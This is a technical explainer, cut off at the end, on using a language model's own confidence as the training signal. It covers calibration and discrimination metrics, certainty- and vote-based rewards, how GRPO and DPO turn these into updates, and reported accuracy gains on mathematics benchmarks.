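# Using a language model's own confidence, aligned with correctness, as the training signal for self-improvement

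## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be aligned with correctness?

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws the next token from that distribution. Generating a response already produces these probabilities, so obtaining them takes no extra computation. Nearly all the probability may be on "Paris" after a question about the capital of France, while it may be spread over dozens of tokens halfway through a hard integral. Confidence is any number, computed from a model or stated in its output, meant to express how likely its response is to be right. It is aligned with correctness when answers with higher confidence are right more often, which is a separate meaning from alignment with human values.

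The question matters because of how developers train language models after their initial training on large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses and a second model learns to predict their preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the final answer against a key or runs the generated code against tests. Both methods need people to supply the preferences, answer keys or tests. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) points out that human annotation is expensive and can introduce bias, that mathematics needs expert solutions, and that code needs test suites and environments to run them in. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adds that as models reach or pass human expertise in a specialised field, reliable answers become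 hard to get, whatever the budget.

The proposal is to reward a model for its own confidence instead of for matching an answer key. Zhao and colleagues took an existing training algorithm and replaced only its reward, using self-certainty, a measure of how peaked the model's next-token predictions are. A reward computed only from the model's own outputs or probabilities is called an internal reward. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, compare the situation to an exam, where a student with no outside help reworks a problem until reasonably sure of the answer. They acknowledge that confidence does not guarantee correctness. Whether such a reward improves the model therefore depends on how closely confidence and correctness go together, and in what sense.

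### Origins in classifiers that label their own data

The idea is older than language models and comes from semi-supervised learning, where a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The usual training objective rewards correct predictions on the labelled examples. In 2004, Grandvalet and Bengio's *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* added a term that penalises the entropy of the predictions on the unlabelled ones. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and is zero when one class has all of it and highest when all classes have equal shares. The penalty therefore pushes the classifier towards confident predictions on the unlabelled examples.

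Grandvalet and Bengio said explicitly that this cannot work without assumptions, because unlabelled inputs provide information about the labels only if the two are related in a known way. They assumed that the classes are well separated, so that a boundary that avoids the data will tend to fall in the gap between classes. On artificial two-class data, averaged over 75 set-ups, the method had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the same classifier without the unlabelled data and 10.4% for one that had every label. The unlabelled examples helped most where the classes overlapped little. In another experiment, the true boundary ran through the middle of each cluster, violating the assumption. The method's performance did not suffer there, but only because cross-validation, which tests settings on held-out labelled examples, reduced the weight of the entropy term almost to zero.

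In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee (2013) trained a model on unlabelled examples by treating the class it gave the highest probability as the true label. This pushes predictions towards probabilities of 0 or 1, so Lee treats pseudo-labelling as equivalent to the entropy penalty. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, pseudo-labelling cut the error rate from 21.89% to 16.15% with 100 labelled examples, and from 8.57% to 5.03% with 600.

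Lee kept the labelled digits in the objective throughout, gave the pseudo-labels no weight at first and phased them in. This caution is justified because further training on pseudo-labels makes the classifier worse if the initial error rate is too high, as *Pseudo-Representation Labeling Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) warns. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) describes another hazard: a large network can become very confident without improving its predictions, simply by producing larger logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities.

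Prabhudesai and colleagues trace their method to Tent, which adapts a trained model to new, unlabelled data by minimising the entropy of its predictions on that data. Training a language model on confidence alone also uses no labels. Neither objective includes the labelled examples that Grandvalet and Bengio used to determine when to ignore the unlabelled data, so both methods rely on what the model learned in earlier training.

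### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can track correctness in two ways, and a model may manage one without the other.

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, and gets 80 right. They also found that modern networks are often poorly calibrated. On a standard image-recognition test, a 110-layer network was more accurate than an old 5-layer one, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the old network's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy.

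The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is their total number. Zero is perfect.

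Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it also applies to measures such as self-certainty that are not probabilities and cannot be calibrated in their raw form.

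The Brier score responds to both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - c_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports it beside ECE, as a check that the findings do not hang on one choice of metric.

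These measures can give very different results. Suppose two models each answer the same question many times and get it right 70% of the time. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. Model B gives 0.95 to its right answers and 0.85 to its wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in right answers | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
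| ECE (ten equal bins) | 0 | 0.29 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.219 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, since it claims 70% and delivers 70%. But its confidence cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Model B is badly overconfident. Its right answers have a gap of 0.05 and its wrong ones a gap of 0.85, so its ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29. Yet anyone who saw its scores could pick out every error, by drawing a line at 0.9. The Brier score hardly separates the two models, because B's gain in discrimination almost exactly offsets its loss in calibration. (ECE also depends on the bins. With five instead of ten, all of B's answers fall into one bin and its ECE drops to 0.22, though nothing about the model has changed.)

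Real models show the same split between discrimination and calibration in a milder form. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) measured confidence from token probabilities in five open models. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday situations continue, Qwen3 4B and GLM4 9B discriminated about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.809 and 0.827. But Qwen3 4B's calibration error (ECE) was 0.182, about eleven times GLM4 9B's 0.016. Which measure matters for training depends on how the training algorithm uses the confidence score.

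### From a reward to a weight update

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. One complete response sampled during training is a rollout. The standard objective, as He and colleagues give it, is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr]$$

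where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a rollout, $r$ the reward and $\pi_\theta$ the model under training. The second term is the KL penalty. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this training. It is zero when the two agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away, and a higher price means a more conservative update.

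Most of the work on confidence as a reward uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trained a second network of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm could tell whether a given response had done better or worse than expected. GRPO drops the second network. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ rollouts, scores them all, and compares each with the rest of its group. The result is the advantage of rollout $i$:

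$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the rollout receives this advantage. A positive value makes those tokens more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. A clipping rule limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the objective in a single update. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per problem and set $\beta$ to 0.04. Zhao and colleagues, who used self-certainty as the reward, sampled 7 rollouts per problem in their main experiments and set $\beta$ to 0.005, which made the penalty for drifting from the reference model much weaker.

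### What the group comparison cancels

Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change the advantages. Suppose each rollout's reward $r_i$ becomes $r'_i = a r_i + b$, with $a$ positive. The group mean becomes $a \cdot \text{mean}(r) + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a \cdot \text{std}(r)$. Subtracting the mean cancels $b$, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels $a$.

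Model B's confidence, for example, equals 0.85 plus 0.1 times the mark that an answer key would give. In a group of ten rollouts with seven right, B's confidence and the key both yield an advantage of +0.65 for each right answer and −1.53 for each wrong one. GRPO would therefore make the same update whether it trained on B's confidence or on the truth, so B's uniform overconfidence does no harm here, despite an ECE of 0.29.

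Model A does worse because it supplies no signal, even though it is perfectly calibrated. Its rewards are all 0.7, so every numerator is zero, and so is the standard deviation. Implementations commonly add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) describes, and the advantages are then all zero. Others discard the group. In the experiments of *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a prompt whose eight rollouts all earned the same reward contributed nothing to that step.

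The cancellation covers only shifts and rescalings, whereas AUROC stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the scores. For example, if three rollouts have confidences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the middle one is below the mean of 0.53, so GRPO pushes it down. Taking the square root of each confidence preserves the order but puts the middle rollout just above the new mean, so GRPO pushes it up. A distortion that stretches some parts of the scale more than others can therefore change the update even when the ranking is perfect.

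The result also depends on the division by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits this division. A constant shift in the rewards still cancels in Dr. GRPO, but their scale does not. Model B's advantages would be +0.03 and −0.07, a tenth of what an answer key would produce, while the KL penalty would keep the same weight. Bay and Yearick (2026) argue in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the treatment of the standard deviation determines where learning happens and how strongly. With internal rewards, dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise as much as information. If model A's confidence were 0.699 on five rollouts and 0.701 on the other five, for reasons unrelated to correctness, GRPO would assign them advantages of −1 and +1.

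A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that confidence will be a useful reward for GRPO. GRPO compares rollouts only with others for the same prompt, but Xie and colleagues, like most who report AUROC, compute it over all the questions in a task. A model might get an easy question right 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, and give every answer to the easy question a confidence of 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.1. Over an equal number of answers to each, its ECE would be 0 and its AUROC 0.90. Within either question, though, its AUROC would be 0.5, and GRPO would get no training signal because every answer has the same confidence.

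Zhao and colleagues motivate their method partly by observing that language models are less confident on difficult problems. That is a difference between questions, and it could hold even if a model's confidence didn't help distinguish better from worse answers to the same question. They also cite earlier work in which self-certainty helped select good answers from several candidates for the same question, which is much closer to what a group-relative method needs.

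## How is confidence measured and turned into a training signal?

GRPO needs a score that differs between responses to the same question and tends to be higher for the correct ones. Researchers have tried many such scores, most of which He and colleagues sort into two families. Certainty-based rewards use the probabilities the model computes while writing one response. Agreement-based rewards, which He and colleagues call ensemble-based, compare several responses to the same prompt. In other methods, the model judges a response after writing it.

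### Certainty within one response

In the formulas below, $y$ is a response of $|y|$ tokens, $y_t$ is its token at step $t$, and $p_t$ is the model's probability distribution over the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ at that step. The simplest measure is the mean log-probability of the tokens in the response:

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_t(y_t)$$

The mean log-probability per token has a maximum of zero, and raising $e$ to it gives a typical probability per token. A mean of −0.10 corresponds to about 0.90 per token, and −0.40 to about 0.67. This mean is one of two rewards that He and colleagues list for EM-RL, a method that Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (2025).

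Multiplying the token probabilities instead of averaging their logarithms gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{|y|} p_t(y_t)$$

In *Confidence Is All You Need*, Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025) built their method, RLSC (reinforcement learning via self-confidence), on this quantity. A response's probability falls with every added token, so rewarding it favours short responses. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 100 tokens has a probability of about 3 in 100,000, and one of 200 tokens has a probability of less than 1 in a billion. Li and colleagues noticed that their trained models gave shorter answers, but they did not measure how much shorter.

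Both quantities depend only on the tokens that the model happened to draw. Token entropy uses the whole distribution at each step:

$$H(p_t) = -\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

In RENT, Prabhudesai and colleagues average token entropy over the response and use the negative of that average as the reward. EM-RL's second reward is also negative token entropy, but Zhao and colleagues describe it as a sum, while He and colleagues write it as an average. Unlike an average, a sum penalises longer responses even when the model is equally sure of every token.

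For entropy to work as a training signal in GRPO, it must vary with quality within a single question. *ExTra* (2026) examined 600 partial responses to hard problems and compared their mean token entropy with their chance of leading to a correct completion. Lower entropy went with a better chance, but the within-problem correlation was weak (−0.229). Entropy was still a better predictor than any of the 20 alternatives in the comparison.

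Intuitor, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses self-certainty, which is the average divergence between a uniform distribution $U$ over the vocabulary and the model's prediction:

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_t) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\log\bigl(|\mathcal{V}|\,p_t(v)\bigr)$$

Negative entropy is also a divergence from uniform, up to a constant, but with the two distributions in the opposite order: $-H(p_t) = D_{\text{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,U) - \log|\mathcal{V}|$. He and colleagues call the two measures functionally similar. Zhao and colleagues consider the order critical, and cite earlier findings that self-certainty is less biased towards long responses than entropy and becomes more useful for picking the best answer as the number of candidates grows.

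The order determines which tokens count. Entropy weights each token by its own probability, so very unlikely tokens hardly affect it. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it depends heavily on how close to zero the model puts the unlikely ones. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the two measures can disagree outright:

| | Near coin toss | Clear favourite |
|---|---|---|
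| Token probabilities | 0.5, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Self-certainty | 2.42 | 2.08 |
| Negative entropy | −0.71 | −0.17 |
| Gap between top two | 0.002 | 0.96 |

Self-certainty is higher for the distribution split almost evenly between two tokens, because the model has almost ruled out the other two. The measures may still rank whole responses similarly when averaged over hundreds of tokens, but the formulas don't guarantee this.

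The last row of the table is the measure behind RLSF (reinforcement learning from self-feedback), which van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues presented in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025). For the $M$ tokens that make up the final answer, it averages the gap between the most probable token and the runner-up:

$$c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl[p_i^{(1)} - p_i^{(2)}\bigr]$$

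Here $p_i^{(1)}$ and $p_i^{(2)}$ are the highest and second-highest probabilities at the $i$-th answer token. Van Niekerk and colleagues prefer the gap between them over the top probability alone because it also reflects how strong the nearest alternative was. Measuring the gap only over answer tokens keeps routine wording from diluting the score. But an answer that only copies the last line of a derivation can have a gap near 1 even if the derivation is wrong.

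### Agreement between responses

Two derivations can use different words and reach the same result. A whole-response probability treats them as different outcomes, while a vote over final answers counts them together. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, made such a vote the reward for reinforcement learning. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the method trains on the unlabelled questions of the test itself. A program extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each of $N$ responses, finds the most common answer $\hat{a}$, and assigns

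$$r_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i = \hat{a}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

SRT, another method in He and colleagues' survey, uses the same rule. The winning answer needs only more votes than any other, not more than half, despite the name "majority vote".

A majority vote estimates the model's most likely answer, and it needs many responses to do so reliably. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 40%. A vote among 5 responses picks the right answer 68% of the time, and a vote among 65 does so about 95% of the time. If the model instead gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, adding responses makes the vote more likely to choose the wrong label. Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question. *ETTRL* (2025) tries to reduce the computation this requires by having responses share their opening text and branch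 only at tokens where the model's entropy is high.

A further complaint, from *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that voting reduces dozens of responses to one label and discards the rest of the distribution. EMPO, the method of *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), retains more of it. It groups responses by meaning and rewards each in proportion to the size of its group:

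$$r_i = \frac{|C(y_i)|}{G}$$

where $C(y_i)$ is the cluster containing response $y_i$ and $G$ is the number of responses. This pushes down semantic entropy, the entropy of the distribution over meanings instead of over tokens.

If eight responses split four, three and one between three answers, a majority vote in GRPO gives responses with the most common answer an advantage of +1 and all the others −1. With EMPO's reward, the advantages are +0.77, −0.26 and −2.32, so the second most common answer is penalized only slightly and the rarest heavily. EMPO also filters out questions where semantic entropy is very high, because the answers are unreliable, and those where it is already low, because further training risks overconfidence.

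Other variants change where the votes come from or how much they count. Co-Reward adds a vote over responses to a paraphrase of the question, and RLCCF pools the votes of several models. According to *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), RESTRAIN replaces the single winning label with soft weights and penalises low-confidence responses. That paper's own method accepts a positive label only when consensus is strong, and adds negative labels for answers the model should move away from.

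### Asking the model about its own response

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, especially in a multiple-choice test. In *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that is asked about the temperature of ice and correctly picks 0°C, but reasons that 32°C is a boiling point. Voting on final answers rewards that reasoning as much as any other that ends in 0°C.

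Their method, CORE-PO, therefore scores the reasoning too. It uses P(True), the probability that the model answers "true" when a prompt asks whether a piece of text is correct. The prompt shows the question, the reasoning and two options, A for true and B for false, and the confidence is the probability of A. One version judges the reasoning as a whole. Another goes through it statement by statement and averages the results. A similar prompt then asks whether the answer is correct given the reasoning, and the final score is the product:

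$$C(r,a \mid x) = C(r \mid x)\; C(a \mid x, r)$$

where $r$ is the reasoning, $a$ the answer and $x$ the question.

Before training, Jang and colleagues tested whether this score could identify sound reasoning. They sampled 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B to each question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each question, they selected one response by its share of the vote and another by the combined P(True) score. OpenAI's o4-mini then judged the reasoning. Many of the responses chosen by vote had the right answer but faulty reasoning, and the P(True) score tracked sound reasoning more closely. The judge was also a language model, so its errors affect the comparison.

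The most direct approach is to have the model write down its confidence, as a percentage or in words such as "almost certain". This works without access to the model's probabilities. But models may repeat the same few values, which weakens the reward signal. If all seven responses in a group come with "95%", GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. A written score can also measure something other than confidence. SR-PO, a method that Jang and colleagues used for comparison, has the model grade its own responses and gives higher marks to those that involve expert-level knowledge. Such a grade measures the apparent quality of a response, which may differ from its chance of being right.

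### What each measure needs

| Measure | Method | What it requires | Cost beyond sampling the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | EM-RL | Probability of each sampled token | Almost none |
| Whole-response probability | RLSC | Probability of each sampled token | Almost none |
| Negative token entropy | RENT, EM-RL | Full distribution at every step | Little, if sampling retains the distributions |
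| Self-certainty | Intuitor | Full distribution at every step | Little, if sampling retains the distributions |
| Gap between top two tokens | RLSF | Top two probabilities, and an answer that can be located | A short continuation to identify the answer |
| Majority vote | TTRL, SRT | An answer that can be extracted and compared | Many responses per question |
| Share of meaning cluster | EMPO | A way to tell whether two responses mean the same | Several responses, and comparisons between them |
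| P(True) of reasoning and answer | CORE-PO | Probability of the option "true" | At least two further passes per response |
| Stated confidence | Various | Text only | A few more generated tokens |

Access to probabilities is rarely an obstacle in training, since anyone who can update a model's weights can also read its output probabilities. It does matter for models available only through a service that returns text. Voting's need for an extractable answer is more restrictive. He and colleagues note that mathematics suits voting because its answers have a clear format, while many general tasks have no suitable criterion for deciding whether two responses agree. A certainty score doesn't need an extractable answer, so it can be computed for an essay, but it may not be a good measure of the essay's quality.

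Certainty-based rewards also save less compute than they appear to. A certainty score needs only one response, but GRPO still needs a group of responses to compute an advantage. The saving comes from using a smaller group, such as Intuitor's 7 responses compared with TTRL's 64.

### Internal rewards in GRPO

Intuitor is ordinary GRPO with self-certainty as the reward. In each update of Zhao and colleagues' main experiments, the model sampled 7 responses to each of 128 mathematics problems, 896 in all, and the algorithm turned their self-certainty scores into advantages within each group of 7. It then adjusted the weights to maximise, for each token,

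$$\min\bigl(\rho_t A,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

minus the KL penalty. Here $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model sampled it, and $A$ is the advantage of the response. Once a token with a positive advantage has become more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as probable, raising it further gains nothing.

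The formula treats the advantage as a fixed number, so the update makes some sampled responses more likely relative to others, without directly sharpening the distributions that produced the self-certainty score. The model becomes more confident on average because it was already confident in the favoured responses. Zhao and colleagues argue that this can change how the model works through a problem, for example by encouraging more detailed reasoning that leaves it surer of the answer.

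Training on code used twice the group size (14 responses), twice the KL penalty (0.01) and a third of the learning rate, and stopped after 50 updates. RENT follows the same procedure with negative entropy as the reward.

TTRL instead uses a vote among 64 responses to each question, then trains on only 32 of them to save computation. If the vote is unanimous, every response gets the same reward, so the question has no effect on training. If every answer is different, each has one vote. Zuo and colleagues' pseudo-code would then select whichever answer came first, and GRPO would strongly reinforce an arbitrary response. This should be rare with 64 responses, but an answer that wins by a small margin causes a milder form of the same problem.

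### Preference pairs

Instead of using the score as a reward, one can use it only to decide which of two responses is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains on the pair. If $y^w$ is the preferred response and $y^l$ the other, the standard loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l|x)}\right)$$

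where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model raises the preferred response relative to the other, compared with the reference model. Pairs that the model already separates widely have little further effect.

CORE-PO samples 5 responses to each question, scores them with P(True), forms pairs and applies DPO. It is an online method, so the responses come from the model as it changes, while the reference model stays fixed. (The loss printed in Jang and colleagues' paper lacks the leading minus sign and has the two terms swapped. It prefers the same response, but it would push hardest on pairs that are already far apart, so this is probably a misprint.)

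In RLSF, van Niekerk and colleagues build preference pairs from a frozen model's responses. They take the 10 most probable first tokens of a response and let the model continue from each, always choosing the most likely next token. This produces 10 different attempts without random sampling. They then append "So the answer is" to each attempt, let the model complete the sentence, and locate that answer in the original attempt by string matching. They rank the attempts by the probability gap between the top two tokens over that answer. In one version, they train a separate reward model on the rankings and use it to score new responses while PPO updates the language model. In the other, they train the language model directly on the pairs with DPO, which they acknowledge is not strictly reinforcement learning.

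Votes can also supply pairs. SC-PO, another method in Jang and colleagues' comparison, samples 8 responses and forms a pair only if the two answers' vote counts differ by at least 3. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies majority votes together with online DPO.

Unlike in GRPO, distorting the confidence scale has no effect as long as the order of the scores stays the same, because a pair records only which score was higher. Ties aside, AUROC within a question is the chance that, in a random pair of one right and one wrong response, the right one has the higher confidence. However, a tiny difference in confidence counts as much as a large one unless the method sets a minimum gap, as SC-PO does.

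### Fine-tuning on confident or majority answers

The oldest of the three routes is to select some of the model's own responses and train on them as if they were human-written examples. Zuo and colleagues describe a version that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2022, which samples several chains of reasoning, keeps those that end in the majority answer, and fine-tunes the model to reproduce them. The discarded responses don't affect the loss, whereas GRPO with the same vote would train the model to make them less likely.

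RLSC keeps all the responses but weights them by confidence. Li and colleagues began by asking what a majority vote accomplishes, and concluded that it concentrates probability on the likeliest output. They then chose an objective that does this directly, the probability that two independent samples from the model are identical:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[\pi_\theta(y|x)\bigr]$$

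It reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always produces the same response. In practice, they sampled 16 responses per question and minimised, for each one,

$$-\bigl(\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)+\alpha\bigr)\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a frozen copy of the model and $\alpha$ is a small constant. Training lasted only 10 or 20 steps. Li and colleagues found that even a small $\alpha$, such as 0.1, improved convergence and generalisation. But 0.1 is not small next to the probability of a long response. For the 100-token response above, with a probability of about 0.00003, the constant supplies nearly all of the weight. Every sampled response then counts about equally, and the loss is close to plain fine-tuning on the model's own output.

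A third variant uses entropy itself as the loss. Agarwal and colleagues apply their version, EM-FT, to the model's unlabelled outputs, and *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports meaningful gains after as few as 10 steps. Unlike in GRPO, the gradient passes through the entropy. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the loss pushes the first probability towards 1, regardless of which token the model sampled or whether the rest of the response was good.

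### Four rollouts, scored two ways

Suppose a model answers one question four times. Three rollouts end in 12, which is right, and one ends in 15. The model was surest, token by token, while writing the wrong one. With the standard deviation taken over the four rollouts, GRPO computes these advantages:

| Rollout | Answer | Mean log-probability | Majority-vote reward | Advantage from vote | Advantage from mean log-probability |
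|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −0.30 | 1 | +0.58 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 12 | −0.25 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.12 |
| 3 | 12 | −0.40 | 1 | +0.58 | −1.27 |
| 4 | 15 | −0.10 | 0 | −1.73 | +1.50 |

The vote rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so each correct rollout gets 0.25 / 0.433 = +0.58 and the wrong one gets −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.73. An answer key would produce the same numbers, and so would EMPO's cluster reward, because with only two distinct answers its shares of 0.75 and 0.25 standardise to the same values.

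The log-probabilities have a mean of −0.2625 and a standard deviation of 0.108. The wrong rollout is 0.1625 above the mean, so its advantage is +1.50, the largest in the group. Two of the three right rollouts lose probability. The wrong rollout's per-token probability is about 0.90, modestly above the highest among the right rollouts, 0.78, but dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the difference.

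Preference pairs do no better with this measure. It ranks the wrong rollout above all three right ones, so the AUROC within the question is 0. SC-PO's rule would form no pair, because a three-to-one vote is a lead of only 2.

Fine-tuning on majority answers would keep the first three rollouts and drop the fourth. RLSC's result would depend on the constant $\alpha$. If each rollout had 100 tokens, the wrong one would be about 3 million times as probable as the next most probable one, and without $\alpha$ it would get nearly all the weight. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the four weights would differ by less than a tenth of a percent.

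The vote works better here only because the model's most common answer is right. If the right answer were 15, every number in the table except the answer-key rewards would stay the same. The vote would then give the only correct rollout an advantage of −1.73, making it less likely, while mean log-probability would make it more likely.

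## How much accuracy does training on confidence add?

The first reports on these methods appeared in 2025, and nearly all claimed higher scores on mathematics tests, with some gains above 20 percentage points. Most used Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. The base models are trained only to continue text, the Instruct models are trained further to follow instructions, and the Math models specialise in mathematics. The size of the reported gain depends a good deal on which of these models the researchers started from and how they scored it before training.

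### The first results

Zhao and colleagues trained Intuitor on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems. One pass takes about 58 updates. They also ran ordinary GRPO with the answer key. On MATH500, a set of 500 test problems from the same collection, the 3-billion-parameter base model rose from 54.4% to 61.2% with Intuitor and to 63.6% with the key. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it rose from 67.3% to 79.2% with Intuitor and to 82.6% with the key. Training on self-certainty therefore gave about three quarters of the gain from training with the key. A majority-vote reward did better than self-certainty, matching the key on MATH500 and reaching 82.0% on GSM8K.

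More surprisingly, Zhao and colleagues claim that training on mathematics also improved the model's coding. On LiveCodeBench, a test of writing programs, Intuitor raised the 3B model's score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while GRPO with the answer key lowered it to 8.5%. On CRUXEval-O, which asks for the output of a short program, Intuitor raised the score from 23.6% to 41.6%, and GRPO raised it to 34.1%. They attribute this to rewarding the whole response instead of only its final answer.

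However, the LiveCodeBench result depends on the KL penalty and on model size. With no penalty, the trained model scored 8.1%, below the untrained one. In larger models, Intuitor lost its advantage over GRPO, scoring 19.0% against GRPO's 20.0% at 7B and 30.0% against 29.6% at 14B. On CRUXEval-O, it kept a lead of about four points.

Those 14B models were the largest that Zhao and colleagues trained. Qwen2.5 14B went from 67.4% to 77.0% on MATH500, slightly above the 75.8% it reached with GRPO. The original recipe failed at the start of training on the larger models, so the researchers simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled 16 responses per problem.

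Prabhudesai and colleagues tested RENT on six Instruct models with up to 8B parameters. The models trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers, except on GSM8K, where the training and test questions were separate. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct improved from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500, and from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. On GSM8K, it improved only from 90.6% to 91.1%.

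TTRL trains on the test questions too. Zuo and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math 7B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, or from 5 to 13 of the 30 problems. In repeated runs, they got 43.3% twice and 46.7% once, a difference of one problem. They first described the AIME gain as 159% and later as about 211%, but a relative gain is not very informative when the starting score is so low.

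RLSC used the least training, only a few steps on AIME 2024. Li and colleagues reported large gains on other tests afterward, including a rise from 10.7% to 32.4% on Minerva Math, but their smaller 1.5B model fell from 19.2% to 15.8% on GPQA.

Agarwal and colleagues reported that EM-RL on a 7B Qwen model matched or beat reinforcement learning with labelled examples. They also tried EM-INF, a variant that lowers entropy by adjusting the logits during generation, without changing the weights. EM-INF also helped, which suggests that some of the benefit of confidence training can be achieved without training. Van Niekerk and colleagues claimed that RLSF improved performance on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and Jang and colleagues claimed that CORE-PO was more accurate than earlier self-training methods.

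| Method | Model | Training questions | MATH500 before | MATH500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitor | Qwen2.5 3B | MATH training set | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Intuitor | Qwen2.5 14B | MATH training set | 67.4% | 77.0% |
| RENT | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | MATH500 | 76.2% | 82.3% |
| RLSC | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | AIME 2024 | 51.4% | 72.6% |
| TTRL | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | MATH500 | 50.6% | 84.2% |

When He and colleagues reran several of these methods in 2026, they saw early gains too, though accuracy later fell as training went on.

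### Untrained models that scored too low

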